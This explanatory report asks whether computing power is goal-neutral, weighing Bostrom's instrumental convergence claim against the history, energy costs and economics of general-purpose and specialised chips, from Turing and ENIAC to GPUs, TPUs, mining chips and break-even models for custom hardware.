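# Is computing power a goal-neutral resource? General-purpose and specialised hardware

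## What would make computing power a goal-neutral resource?

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out calculations. It depends on chips, the memory and networks that supply them with data, and electricity. Some of this equipment can be switched between tasks by changing only the software. A rack of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips first made for drawing images that now run much of the world's artificial intelligence) can predict how proteins fold one day and train a language model the next. A Bitcoin-mining chip can do neither, because it is built to compute one mathematical function repeatedly on slightly different inputs, and no software can make it do anything else.

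In many arguments about advanced AI, compute is like money, useful whatever its owner wants. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, counts extra computing power among the resources that a superintelligent agent would have reason to gather under a very wide range of aims. If so, an observer could predict that such an agent will collect compute without knowing its aims. The collected hardware might also be useful to anyone who took it over, but that is a separate claim. A resource is goal-neutral if it serves a wide range of ultimate aims about equally well and can be moved from one aim to another with little loss. Whether compute meets this definition depends on the hardware. A rack of GPUs fits it well enough, while a mining chip is harder to classify.

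### One machine for every calculation

The case for calling compute neutral starts from mathematics. In the 1930s the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, following a table of rules. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol in front of it, the table specifies what to write, whether to move left, right or not at all, and which state to enter next. Each table defines a different machine that prints one sequence of digits, so the machines described so far are all specialised.

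Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, then showed that a single machine can imitate any of them. This universal machine's tape starts with the other machine's table, written as a string of letters that programmers would now call a program. The universal machine keeps a running record of the other machine's state and tape. It searches the string for the rule that applies, writes a new record with that rule carried out, and repeats the process. The same universal machine can do a different job when only the string is changed.

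The first electronic computers did not work like this. ENIAC, a room-sized machine that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, began running at the end of 1945. It had separate units for adding, multiplying and so on, which its operators wired together in a new pattern for each new problem (Shustek, *Programming the ENIAC*, 2016). *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) quotes a member of the team who later compared this to building a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC parts every time. The number of parts also limited each set-up. The multiplier had 24 controls and each control defined one multiplication, so no set-up could contain more than 24 multiplications.

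A remedy was circulating before ENIAC had done any useful work. A 1945 report on a planned successor, issued under the name of the mathematician John von Neumann, proposed keeping coded instructions in the same memory as the numbers they operate on. Engineers came to call this the stored program. Von Neumann was rather tentative, writing that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". The idea may not have been his, since he had been talking with ENIAC's engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, and Shustek writes that nobody knows who thought of it first. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) includes Eckert's own argument for it, from a 1946 lecture. Problems differ in how much room they need for instructions and how much for data. A designer who provides two separate memories has to guess the right balance in advance, while a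 single memory lets the user settle it later. Whether the builder can finish a machine without knowing what it is for is a good practical test of its neutrality.

ENIAC went through the change. In 1947 Adele Goldstine, who had written the machine's technical manual, drew up a detailed plan to wire its units so that they would decode and carry out a fixed list of numbered instructions, which operators would set on banks of switches. After several revisions, a version of the scheme ran in April 1948, and by May the machine had completed a simulation of nuclear chain reactions for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. By August 1952 it had worked through around 75 problems this way, according to Haigh and colleagues. The converted machine kept mostly the same tubes. It switched between problems far more quickly but lost some performance, according to the Computer History Wiki.

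A similar trade-off arose in 1969 over the design of a calculator chip. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) says that the Japanese firm Busicom wanted a chip that would run only its calculator, but Intel decided to build a processor that software could adapt to calculators or other uses. The engineers who designed that processor, the Intel 4004, recall that Busicom's own plan was already partly programmable (Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, 1996). It used seven chips, with instructions in read-only memory, so that one set could serve desk calculators, billing machines and cash registers. Marcian Hoff, Intel's liaison with Busicom, worried that seven complicated chips in large packages would cost too much and overload Intel's few designers. He proposed simpler circuits and longer programs. Busicom's managers compared the two designs in October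 1969 and chose Intel's because it was simpler and more flexible.

Intel made the chip general-purpose partly to save design work. Its contract gave Busicom exclusive rights, so although the chip could in principle run almost any small program, Intel could legally sell it to only one customer. By May 1971 Intel had won the right to sell it to others in exchange for lowering Busicom's price, but not for use in desktop calculators. The prevailing view inside Intel was that the chip suited calculators and little else, until Federico Faggin, who led its design, built a piece of factory test equipment around one to show otherwise.

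### What universality leaves out

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wrote that universal machines make it unnecessary to design a new machine for each new computing process, "considerations of speed apart". The same essay discusses the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never completed. Turing estimated that it would have run about 100 times slower than the computer then working at Manchester, which was itself slow by the standards of the day. Given enough storage, the two machines are mathematically equivalent, but the difference in speed would matter a great deal to anyone who needed an answer by a deadline.

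Turing's 1936 construction shows one reason why a universal machine is slower than a specialised one. For every step of the machine it imitates, the universal machine has to search the rules, compare symbols and copy out a new record, whereas a machine with those rules built in just takes the step. Modern processors are far better engineered, but they too spend time and energy fetching and decoding instructions, much of which a specialised circuit can skip. Turing's argument does not take energy into account, so by its standard a chip that needs a thousand times as much electricity as another for the same calculation is just as universal.

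So universality determines whether a given machine can do a calculation, but not how long it would take or how much it would cost, which is most of what matters when choosing hardware. Suppose a GPU finishes a calculation in a day and a CPU (central processing unit, the main processor of a laptop or server) needs three years. Both give the same answer, but the CPU's comes too late for an owner who needs it this month. An agent with a warehouse full of unsuitable chips may have enormous computing capacity on paper but little it can use.

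The mining chip fails more completely because it is not universal. It cannot compute a protein structure, however long it runs or however much electricity it uses.

### From the CPU to the hardwired model

Several designs fall between a processor that runs any program and a circuit that does one calculation. A chip that does one family of calculations faster than a CPU, or with less energy, is usually called an accelerator. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip for one application. The table lists the main types, roughly from most to least flexible.

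| Chip | What its owner can still make it do after manufacture |
|---|---|
| CPU | Run any program that fits in memory, including programs that jump about unpredictably |
| GPU | Run many kinds of program, though it runs them fast only if the work splits into thousands of similar pieces |
| FPGA (field-programmable gate array) | Turn into a different circuit, when the owner loads a new plan of connections between its blocks of logic |
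| Tensor processor | Run different neural networks, and other work that consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers |
| ASIC | Carry out its one application on new inputs, perhaps with a few settings to adjust |
| Hardwired-model chip | Run one AI model on new inputs; the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are part of the circuit |

The order is only approximate. An FPGA can be configured as almost any digital circuit that fits on it, which arguably makes it more flexible than a GPU, but redesigning the circuit takes specialist work and the result runs slower than the same circuit in fixed silicon. Most engineers would class a tensor processor as an ASIC, though one with a broad application.

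The hardwired-model chip in the last row is a difficult case. Its circuitry is nearly as rigid as a mining chip's, with one set of numbers fixed in one arrangement for as long as the chip lasts. But if the model is a capable language model, the single calculation the chip performs has many uses, and people can have it draft a contract, correct a student's French or plan a burglary. A list of what a chip's circuits can do is therefore a poor guide to how many purposes the chip can serve.

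### Two tests of neutrality

Economists would classify chips as capital, meaning durable things, such as a baker's oven, that people make in order to produce something else. Capital varies in how easily it moves between uses. Asset specificity measures this as the share of an asset's value that its owner loses when it goes to its next-best use. If the asset is worth V where it is and W in the next-best place, its specificity is 1 − W/V. A van worth $20,000 to a baker and $18,000 to a florist has a specificity of 0.1. A steel mould for one company's bottle, worth $20,000 on the production line and $400 as scrap, has a specificity of 0.98.

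In the literature on AI, a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses deliberately strange examples, such as an agent that only wants to calculate decimal places of pi, or one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations.

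Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests an admittedly arbitrary cut-off for how wide a range of goals a convergent strategy must serve. It considers all the short computer programs that could serve as a workable description of a goal, and it calls a class of strategies convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of those goals, the best strategy an agent could find falls within the class. On this definition, a convergence claim is about most goals, not all, so a few odd exceptions do not refute it.

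"Goal-neutral" combines two claims that need separate tests. The first, about demand, is that agents with different final goals would want the resource. The second, about transfer, is that one agent's stock could serve another agent's goal without losing most of its value. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about demand. Asset specificity bears on transfer, provided that the next-best use serves a different goal and isn't another task for the same one.

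A thing can pass either test and fail the other. Spectacles are in general demand, since nearly everyone with weak eyes wants them whatever their other goals, but they transfer badly because a pair with one person's prescription is of little use to most other people. Church bells are the opposite case. Only people with a particular purpose would cast one, but an army that captures the church can melt the bronze down for cannon. Transfer can also fail for reasons unrelated to circuits, as it did when a contract kept the early 4004 from other buyers.

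The result of the demand test depends on how narrowly the resource is described. Arbital illustrates the general point with pickaxes. "Acquire resources" is such a broad strategy that some version of it is probably best for most goals, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is much narrower, and something else will probably beat it. Similarly, perhaps almost every capable agent would want more calculations per second, but they would not necessarily want the same chips. One might order GPUs and another a circuit designed for its own peculiar problem, and neither would value the other's hardware much. When compute is described as specific chips, it looks more like spectacles, which are made for one wearer, than like money.

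Bostrom's wording allows for this. He says mature technology could process basic resources (time, space, matter and free energy) to serve almost any goal. A finished chip is matter that has already been heavily processed, according to someone's decisions about its use. A particular chip could therefore fail both tests even if silicon and electricity pass them.

### Method, task and final goal

Calling a chip "specialised" can mean that it is specialised for a task, a method or a final goal, and only the last of these bears directly on whether computing power is goal-neutral. A task is a calculation with an input and a desired output, such as choosing a move in chess. A method is a procedure for doing the task. A chess program can examine millions of positions by fixed rules, or examine fewer and score each with a neural network. A chip with the fixed rules built into its circuits helps little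 with the neural network. If the neural network method turns out to play better, the chip loses most of its value, even though the task and the owner's reason for wanting to win haven't changed.

Task-specific hardware does one kind of calculation, while goal-specific hardware is useful for only one final goal. If Busicom had got a chip that could only do a calculator's arithmetic, the chip would have been extremely task-specific. But it would not have been goal-specific, because a famine charity and an arms dealer could use the same calculator for very different goals. Even the mining chip indirectly serves many goals as long as bitcoins sell for money, since its owner can spend the proceeds on anything.

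A chip that performs only one task is goal-specific if exactly one final goal involves that task. Nobody can tell this from a circuit diagram alone, because it depends on what other goals involve. It also depends on which goals are counted. Almost anything is wanted for its own sake by some conceivable agent, so in practice the question is whether any agent likely to exist has a use for the task.

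Bostrom's pi-calculating agent comes close to a real case. A circuit that only computes decimals of pi would give that agent exactly what it wants. A few mathematicians might also want some of the digits, but far fewer than the circuit could produce. The circuit differs from the calculator chip because its owner values the output itself, while a sum is almost always a step towards something else. Yet the same agent would also have to find energy, plan ahead and maintain its machines, and those tasks belong to T(g) for many other goals.

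## Why does specialised hardware do the same work with less time and energy?

A CPU uses only a small part of its energy for arithmetic. Most of the rest goes on handling instructions and moving data. A specialised chip does the same arithmetic with much less of this overhead.

Saving energy also saves time, because heat limits how fast engineers can run a chip. Power is the energy of each operation multiplied by the number of operations per second. With a limit of 100 watts, a chip that uses a nanojoule (a billionth of a joule) per operation can do 100 billion operations a second, and a chip that uses a tenth as much can do a trillion. For decades chipmakers reduced the energy per operation by shrinking transistors and lowering their voltage. Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* that voltages had essentially stopped falling by the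 mid-2000s, so a chip can now hold more transistors than it can run at once within its power limit. Designers can use the surplus transistors for specialised circuits that sit idle most of the time.

### One multiplication inside a CPU

Suppose a program multiplies two 16-bit whole numbers. The CPU fetches the multiply instruction from a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. It then decodes the instruction, working out from its bits which circuit to use and where the two numbers are. It reads the numbers from registers, a few dozen storage slots beside the arithmetic circuits, sends them through the multiplier and writes the result to another register. If the numbers aren't already in registers, the CPU must first fetch and decode other instructions to load them.

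Pedram and colleagues give the energy that several of these steps use on a chip made with a 45-nanometre process, which dates from about 2008. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Step, for 16-bit numbers | Energy (pJ) | Relative to the multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 0.62 | 1 |
| Add two numbers | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Use one register in a set of 16 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Use an on-chip memory of about 4,000 numbers | 8 | 13 |
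| Use an on-chip memory of about 32,000 numbers | 11 | 18 |
| Use DRAM, the main memory on separate chips | 640 | 1,000 |

Reading two registers and writing a third uses 0.36 pJ, over half as much energy as the multiplication itself. Much of the remaining energy goes into moving data over distance. The energy needed to access a memory grows roughly with the square root of its size, because a bigger memory has longer wires. In the talk *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Dally (2023), chief scientist of the GPU maker Nvidia, says that an addition uses about as much energy as moving its data ten micrometres across a chip.

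The table leaves out fetching and decoding the instruction, which on a large CPU use far more energy than the addition itself. By Dally's figures, one instruction on the ARM Cortex-A15, a processor for phones and similar devices, takes about 250 pJ, while a 16-bit addition in the same generation of silicon takes 0.032 pJ, about 1/8,000 as much. A multiplication uses three or four times as much energy as an addition, so it would still account for well under a thousandth of the instruction's energy.

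The A15 uses rather a lot of energy for a processor, partly because it has circuits that find instructions further ahead in the program that can run early or in parallel. Lecture slides by DeHon (2017) reproduce measurements in which a multiplication on the A15 took between 4.5 and 5 times as much energy as on the simpler Cortex-A7. The share of energy that goes to arithmetic therefore depends a good deal on the processor and on the size of the numbers.

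Even when the numbers are larger, fetching them from off-chip memory takes far more energy than doing the arithmetic. Engineers often take their energy figures from Horowitz's *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) restates these as 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (pJ) for a floating-point operation (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point), 10 to 100 pJ for a cache access and 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory. By these figures, the arithmetic accounts for less than 0.3 per cent of the energy when even one number has to come from off the chip.

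These energy figures are for 45-nanometre chips, and the imbalance between arithmetic and memory access is worse in newer ones. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* also cites later figures from Google, which show that the energy used by a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 pJ to 1.31 pJ by the 7-nanometre generation, while a memory access still used 1,300 pJ.

### Parallelism, regularity, locality and low precision

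Thompson and Spanuth list four properties, taken from a standard textbook, that make a calculation suitable for specialised hardware. The calculation should split into many parts that can run at once (parallelism), follow a stable and predictable pattern (regularity), need few memory accesses (locality) and still work with numbers that have fewer digits (low precision).

Parallelism lets one instruction do more work. Dally estimates that fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its numbers takes about 30 pJ on a 45-nanometre chip. If the instruction then does a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, the arithmetic uses 1.5 pJ, about 5 per cent of the total. An instruction that multiplies two small grids of 16-bit numbers has the same 30 pJ of overhead but uses 110 pJ for arithmetic, nearly 80 per cent of the total.

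Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server CPU from 2016 with an Nvidia P100, a GPU from the same year. They count 28 parallel calculations on the CPU and 3,584 on the GPU. The GPU runs at 1.1 gigahertz, about a third of the CPU's clock speed, so on these figures it can do about 40 to 50 times as many calculations per second. This somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, because 28 is the number of program threads the CPU can run at once, and each of its 14 cores can also apply one instruction to several numbers. In Nvidia's list of programs well suited to GPUs, the speed-ups ranged from 5 times for a plasma physics code to more than 35 times for an image-recognition network.

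Hardware can save time and energy when its calculations are predictable. A CPU has large caches and circuits for predicting which way a program will branch because its designers can't know what the next program will do. If a calculation always takes the same steps in the same order, designers can schedule it in advance so that each number reaches the right circuit on time. A GPU relies on this regularity to some extent. The P100 can move almost ten times as much data per second as the Intel CPU, but it takes 80 clock cycles to fetch data from its nearest cache, compared with 5 to 12 for the CPU. The delay does little harm if the program can request its data early enough.

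Locality depends partly on the algorithm, and programmers can often improve it. Pedram and colleagues give the example of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers. Computing the answer row by row means rereading the whole second grid for every row, which takes about n³ memory accesses. A program can instead cut the grids into b-by-b blocks, small enough to keep on the chip, and finish as much work as possible on each block before fetching another. This reduces the off-chip accesses to 2n³/b + 2n². With n = 1,000 and b = 100, that is 22 million instead of about a billion, for the same arithmetic. A designer who knows that a chip will only multiply grids can give it on-chip memory of the right size in the right places.

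Low precision saves energy because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and fewer wires. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. In figures from Pedram and colleagues, a 64-bit floating-point multiplication takes 20 pJ, 32 times as much as a 16-bit whole-number multiplication. A CPU needs the long format because some of its users need the accuracy, but a chip for comparing pixels can omit that format because pixels have only a few hundred levels of brightness.

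### What engineers have measured

Specialised chips for jobs with all four properties can use hundreds of times less energy than a CPU. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) examined what causes such a gap in the encoding of high-definition H.264 video. Their baseline design, with four general-purpose processors, used 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC for the same job. The gap was similar for a commercial chip. Intel's heavily optimised software on a Pentium 4 needed about 2,000 millijoules per frame and the ASIC needed 4, after adjustments for picture size and chip generation.

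An H.264 encoder saves space by finding, for each block of pixels, the most similar block in an earlier frame, then storing only the movement and the small remaining difference. To find the match, it subtracts one block from another, pixel by pixel, and adds up the differences, repeating this for different positions. The two stages that do this used 92 per cent of the baseline's energy. Each subtraction needs only 8 to 16 bits and a fraction of a picojoule (pJ), but the baseline processors used about 140 pJ on every instruction. Eliminating instruction fetching alone would have improved efficiency by less than a third, because the rest of the waste was in the registers, caches, control circuits and the links between them.

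Hameed and colleagues then changed the processors in steps, beginning with features that many programs can use: instructions that work on up to 18 numbers at once, two or three instructions issued together, and single instructions that replace common sequences. These changes cut energy use tenfold, to 50 times the ASIC's. About 90 per cent of the energy was still overhead.

They then added circuits designed for this one algorithm. For the matching stage, they built a grid of 256 units that compares a whole block of 16 by 16 pixels in one clock cycle. The storage around the grid can shift the comparison picture one place in any direction, also in one cycle, and the grid adds up the differences internally without sending them back to a register. With similar circuits for the other stages, the processors came within a factor of three of the ASIC's energy use. General-purpose parallelism had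 reduced the energy gap by a factor of ten, and the custom circuits reduced it by a further factor of about 16.

The 500-fold gap is unusually large. Hameed and colleagues chose video encoding partly for that reason, and they warn against expecting the same gap elsewhere. Floating-point operations use roughly ten times as much energy as the small whole-number operations in the encoder, so in programs that rely on them, overhead is a smaller share of the total. If memory accounts for most of a program's energy use, a processor and an ASIC will use similar amounts.

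Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), a project begun in late 2013, applied the same ideas to the matrix multiplication in neural networks. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), a talk by one of the chip's designers, describes an array of 256 by 256 units, which engineers call systolic because data pulses through it like blood. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum and passes its data to a neighbour. The chip can use a number more than 100 times for each fetch from memory, and the overhead per calculation falls by more than a factor of ten.

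Google's 2017 paper on the TPU reported that the chip was on average 15 to 30 times faster than an Intel server CPU and an Nvidia GPU of the same period at inference, which means running neural networks that have already been trained. The comparison did not cover training. Jouppi says the TPU gave over ten times the performance for each dollar of total cost, including electricity over its lifetime. Google was measuring its own chip on its own programs, though it also paid for the electricity and so had a reason to get the figures right.

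D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built its specialised Anton machines to simulate molecular dynamics, the motion of every atom in a protein and the water around it, in steps of a few millionths of a billionth of a second. Each step depends on the one before, so extra processors can share out the atoms but not the steps, and long simulations are very slow. In 2009 the laboratory reported that its first machine could simulate about a millisecond of motion, roughly 100 times longer than anyone had managed before. The previous record depended on how much computer time other scientists could get as well as on their chips, so the comparison reflects more than chip speed. GPUs have since helped with the same work, and Nvidia's list gives speed-ups of 6 to 34 times over a CPU for molecular dynamics programs.

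Recent measurements tend to compare one accelerator with another. Google Cloud reports from its own January 2026 measurements that its Ironwood TPU causes 3.7 times less carbon emission per calculation than the older TPU v5p, counting both manufacturing and electricity. Since both chips are tensor processors, this comparison is little help in estimating the gain from specialising.

### Amdahl's law

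A chip that does one part of a job 100 times faster rarely finishes the whole job 100 times sooner. If a fraction f of the original running time benefits, and that part runs s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the part of a job that an accelerator can't speed up limits the overall gain. If a job takes 100 minutes and an accelerator can do 95 of those minutes' work 100 times faster, that part shrinks to 0.95 minutes. The other 5 minutes don't change, so the job now takes 5.95 minutes, which is about 17 times faster. An infinitely fast accelerator would only make it 20 times faster.

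The same formula works for energy, so a stage that uses little energy at first can limit the total saving. The video encoder's last stage packs the results into as few bits as possible, and each step depends on the outcome of the one before, so parallel circuits don't help. This stage used 1.7 per cent of the original energy. If Hameed and colleagues had left it unchanged and cut the energy used by everything else to zero, the total saving would have been 59-fold, far short of the 160-fold they reached. Once they had improved the other stages, this one dominated the encoder's energy use, and they had to redesign it separately.

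Memory sets a stricter limit on most programs. Pedram and colleagues put memory's share of a CPU system's energy use at well over half. Replacing the processor with a perfect accelerator would therefore cut energy use by less than half, unless the program also used memory less. They conclude that designing an accelerator starts with the algorithm, and that gains of 10 to 1,000 times are only possible for programs that leave main memory idle nearly all the time. Horowitz co-wrote both this paper and the video study, so they are not quite independent, but the argument depends only on the energy figures and simple arithmetic.

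### The accelerator wall

Specialised chips have kept getting faster since the first of each kind, though often because they, like all chips, gained more and better transistors. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tried to separate this cause from better design, including better algorithms and software. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much faster a chip should get from transistor improvements alone. They then divided each accelerator's actual improvement by this figure and credited what was left to better design.

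Between about 2012 and 2016, the calculations per second from each square millimetre of a Bitcoin-mining chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves only 1.7 for everything else, and the design factor did not improve in the last two years. Video-decoding chips reached up to 64 times the throughput of a 2006 design, but the best performers got slightly less out of their transistors than the 2006 chip did. In five game tests on graphics processors released from 2011 to 2017, frame rates rose by a factor of four to six, and design contributed a factor of between 0.95 and 1.44.

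Fuchs and Wentzlaff infer that when transistors stop improving, accelerators will stop improving soon after, because there are only so many ways to arrange one calculation on a fixed number of transistors. An article on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, gives cryptocurrency mining as the clearest case. After a few one-off improvements to the circuit for mining's single function, designers could make the chips faster only by fitting more copies of that circuit on each one.

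All these comparisons start from a chip that was already specialised, so they leave out the initial gain over a CPU and don't conflict with the 500-fold gap in video encoding. They suggest that a buyer gets most of the benefit of specialisation once, and that later improvements depend on the same factories everyone else uses.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that better chip design can still bring large gains in AI. It models an AI chip called Galileo, made with 12-nanometre transistors, and concludes that it could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use newer 7- and 5-nanometre ones. It estimates that moving a design from 12 to 3 nanometres would speed up typical AI work by at most 2.9 times, compared with the traditionally expected eightfold gain. Amdahl's law again explains the limit, because arithmetic would run about 14 times faster but work that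 is waiting for data from memory wouldn't speed up.

This answers Fuchs and Wentzlaff only in part. Galileo's results come from a model, and they are compared with those of GPUs, which still carry some circuits that AI doesn't need. Replacing GPUs with more specialised chips is another one-off gain. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives an idea of the room for improvement, estimating that an H100 devotes about ten times as many transistors to each 16-bit multiplication as the theoretical minimum for a multiplier. Dally is more hopeful. He thinks energy efficiency can still improve by several factors of ten, though the gains are getting harder to find. But he also counts gains from lower voltages, shorter numbers and skipping multiplications by zero. Some of those require changing the calculation as well as the chip, which AI researchers can do but Bitcoin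 miners can't.

### What the gain costs

A specialised chip avoids the overhead that lets a CPU do work its designers never thought of. Fetching instructions is wasteful when the instruction is always the same, but without fetching, nobody can give the chip a different one. Likewise, a 16-bit multiplier is no use to an engineer whose bridge calculation needs 64 bits.

How well a chip handles a calculation it wasn't designed for depends on what else is on the chip. Hameed and colleagues put their custom circuits inside ordinary processors, so a new program would still run, but without the savings. A GPU does worse. When a program has to follow one long chain of unpredictable steps, nearly all of the P100's 3,584 units are idle, and each wait for the nearest cache lasts at least 15 times as long as on the Intel chip. Thompson and Spanuth wrote in 2018 that the vast majority of software could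 not run on a GPU at all.

Even a company that designs a chip for its own use can guess wrong about what it will need. By late 2014, while a factory was still making the first TPUs, Google's engineers had realised that their real bottleneck was training new neural networks, which the chip did not accelerate. Inference work also kept changing, and *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) includes the lesson that some inference tasks need floating-point arithmetic. For the second TPU, Jouppi and his team started from a conventional processor design and added the matrix circuits to it.

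## When does it pay to build a specialised chip?

Google spent 15 months and, by outside estimates, tens of millions of dollars developing its first TPU. That money was fixed design cost, the one-time cost of designing a chip and preparing its production, which is the same whether the factory makes a hundred chips or a million. The largest item is usually the set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print circuits onto silicon. A company that designs a general-purpose chip also pays for masks, but it can expect to spread the cost over far more buyers. Intel sold about 400 million processors in 2015, according to Thompson and Spanuth.

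Their paper, written in 2018 and published in a shorter form in 2021, estimates how many chips a buyer must need, and how much faster each must be, before a specialised design is worth its cost. The answer depends heavily on how quickly general-purpose chips are improving.

### Why computers and electric motors went different ways

Early computers were worth their price only to a few buyers, such as armed forces and space agencies. Their purchases funded better and cheaper chips, which attracted more buyers, who funded the next improvement. This cycle can continue for decades when a product is useful to many industries, and economists call such a product a general purpose technology. By one estimate, processors improved about 400,000-fold between 1971 and 2016.

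While this cycle lasted, a specialised chip was usually a bad investment. It gave its owner a one-time gain in speed, and then ordinary processors caught up. From 1985 to 2005 they improved by 52 per cent a year on a standard test, or tenfold every five or six years.

Electric motors were once general-purpose too. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach company sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and other hand-powered appliances. A sewing machine with its own built-in motor cost $35, over a quarter of an average household's monthly income. But motors didn't improve fast enough for one cheap design to suit both a fan and a blender. Homes now contain many kinds of motor, and the one in a blender can be 350 times as powerful as the one in a hand-held fan.

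Thompson and Spanuth argue that computing has started to split between general-purpose and specialised chips. When general-purpose chips improve more slowly, people replace them less often, and some users switch to specialised chips. Chipmakers then have less revenue to pay for new factories, so improvement slows again. They call this the fragmenting cycle, and they found signs of it in the 2010s. People went from replacing their PCs every four years to every five or six. The cost of building a leading-edge factory and developing its process was rising by 13 per cent a year, while the chip market grew by 5 per cent. The number of companies with such a factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2016.

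"The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology" predicts that computing will split into a fast lane, which gets specialised chips, and a slow lane, which stays on general-purpose ones. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is in the fast lane because it suits specialised hardware and has a huge market. Databases also have a huge market, but their work arrives unpredictably and is risky to do in parallel. If two people each try to withdraw $100 from an account that holds $125, the bank's computer has to finish one request before it can judge the other. Climate modelling might suit a specialised chip, but there are too few climate modellers to pay for one.

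Some users miss out on specialised chips only because they can't organise a joint order. A cloud company can solve this by paying for the design and renting out the chips, as Google does with its TPUs. But users often can't say beforehand what they would do with a faster chip. Even technically sophisticated companies told Thompson and Spanuth that they were very unsure whether redesign projects would work at all.

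### The break-even formula

The model compares two ways of spending the same money. One buyer gets a specialised chip and keeps it for T years. The other buys a series of general-purpose chips over the same period, each better than the last.

Suppose that a general-purpose chip bought today does one unit of work a year, and call that a chip-year. If the chips on sale improve by a fixed percentage each year, then r = ln(1 + yearly improvement) is the equivalent continuous rate. Adding up the improving performance over T years gives (e^(rT) − 1)/r chip-years. A specialised chip that is S times as fast, and never gets any faster, does S × T chip-years. The two are equal when

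S = (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

This S is the break-even speed-up. A specialised chip has to beat it to be worth buying.

T depends on prices. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either kind of chip costs k to make. They add another k to the general-purpose chip for its share of the maker's fixed costs, because Intel's fixed and variable costs were about equal, so it costs 2k in all. The specialised chip costs k plus F/N, where F is the fixed design cost and N is the number of chips made. Both sellers take the same percentage profit, which cancels out. If each general-purpose chip stays in use for m years, the price of one specialised chip buys

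T = m × (k + F/N) / (2k) = (m/2) × (1 + F/(kN))

years of general-purpose computing.

They set m at 4 years, k at $50 and F at $30 million, the design cost for an older manufacturing process. Designing for the newest process would have cost about $80 million in 2018. Spread over a million chips, the $30 million adds $30 to each one, so a specialised chip costs $80, compared with $100 for a general-purpose chip. T is then 3.2 years. If general-purpose chips improve by 48 per cent a year, the break-even speed-up over that time is 2.

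The two improvement rates in the table come from official US price statistics for 2000–04 and 2008–13. The numbers of chips come from Thompson and Spanuth, and the years of use are this report's own calculations from the formula for T.

| Speed-up over a general-purpose chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Years of use implied | Chips needed at 8% a year | Years of use implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
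| 100 times | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

In the early 2000s, a company that could use about 83,000 chips needed a hundredfold speed-up to justify designing its own, but a decade later a twofold speed-up was enough.

### Chips that would have to last for decades

The 8 per cent thresholds are less convincing given the time periods involved, because few owners would keep a chip running for 17 years, let alone 82. The chip might break or its task might disappear first.

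Take the case of 81,000 chips and suppose that each lasts only six years. The design adds $370 to each chip, which then costs $420, as much as 4.2 general-purpose chips. Used one after another, those would last 16.8 years and do 34.4 chip-years of work. The specialised chip has to do the same work in six years, so it must be 34.4/6, or about 5.7, times as fast. The model's answer was 2. (This calculation, too, is the report's own and not Thompson and Spanuth's.)

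This calculation may be a little harsh. A buyer who needs results within six years would run several general-purpose chips side by side rather than use them one after another over 17 years. Keeping one machine up to date for six years takes one and a half chips, or $150, so $420 pays for 2.8 machines. Together they do about 21 chip-years of work, which makes the break-even speed-up about 3.6.

At low volumes, the same correction lowers the required speed-up instead of raising it. With 15,000 chips, each costs $2,050, enough to keep nearly 14 general-purpose machines running for six years. The specialised chip then needs to be only about 17 times as fast, compared with 100 times in the table. The table's figure is so high because the original model compares today's specialised chip with general-purpose chips up to 82 years in the future, which at 8 per cent a year would be over 500 times faster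 than today's. For the middle row, 27,000 chips and a tenfold speed-up, the two methods happen to agree.

Side-by-side machines are probably the better comparison, since most jobs that suit specialised hardware can be split into parallel parts. If so, Thompson and Spanuth were too optimistic about small speed-ups and too pessimistic about very large ones. Their formula also leaves out electricity, which matters a lot when the alternative to one machine is 14. They also assume that buyers of general-purpose chips get each improvement immediately, although someone who keeps a chip for four years has to wait until the next purchase. Both simplifications make specialised chips look worse than they are.

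### How fast were general-purpose chips improving?

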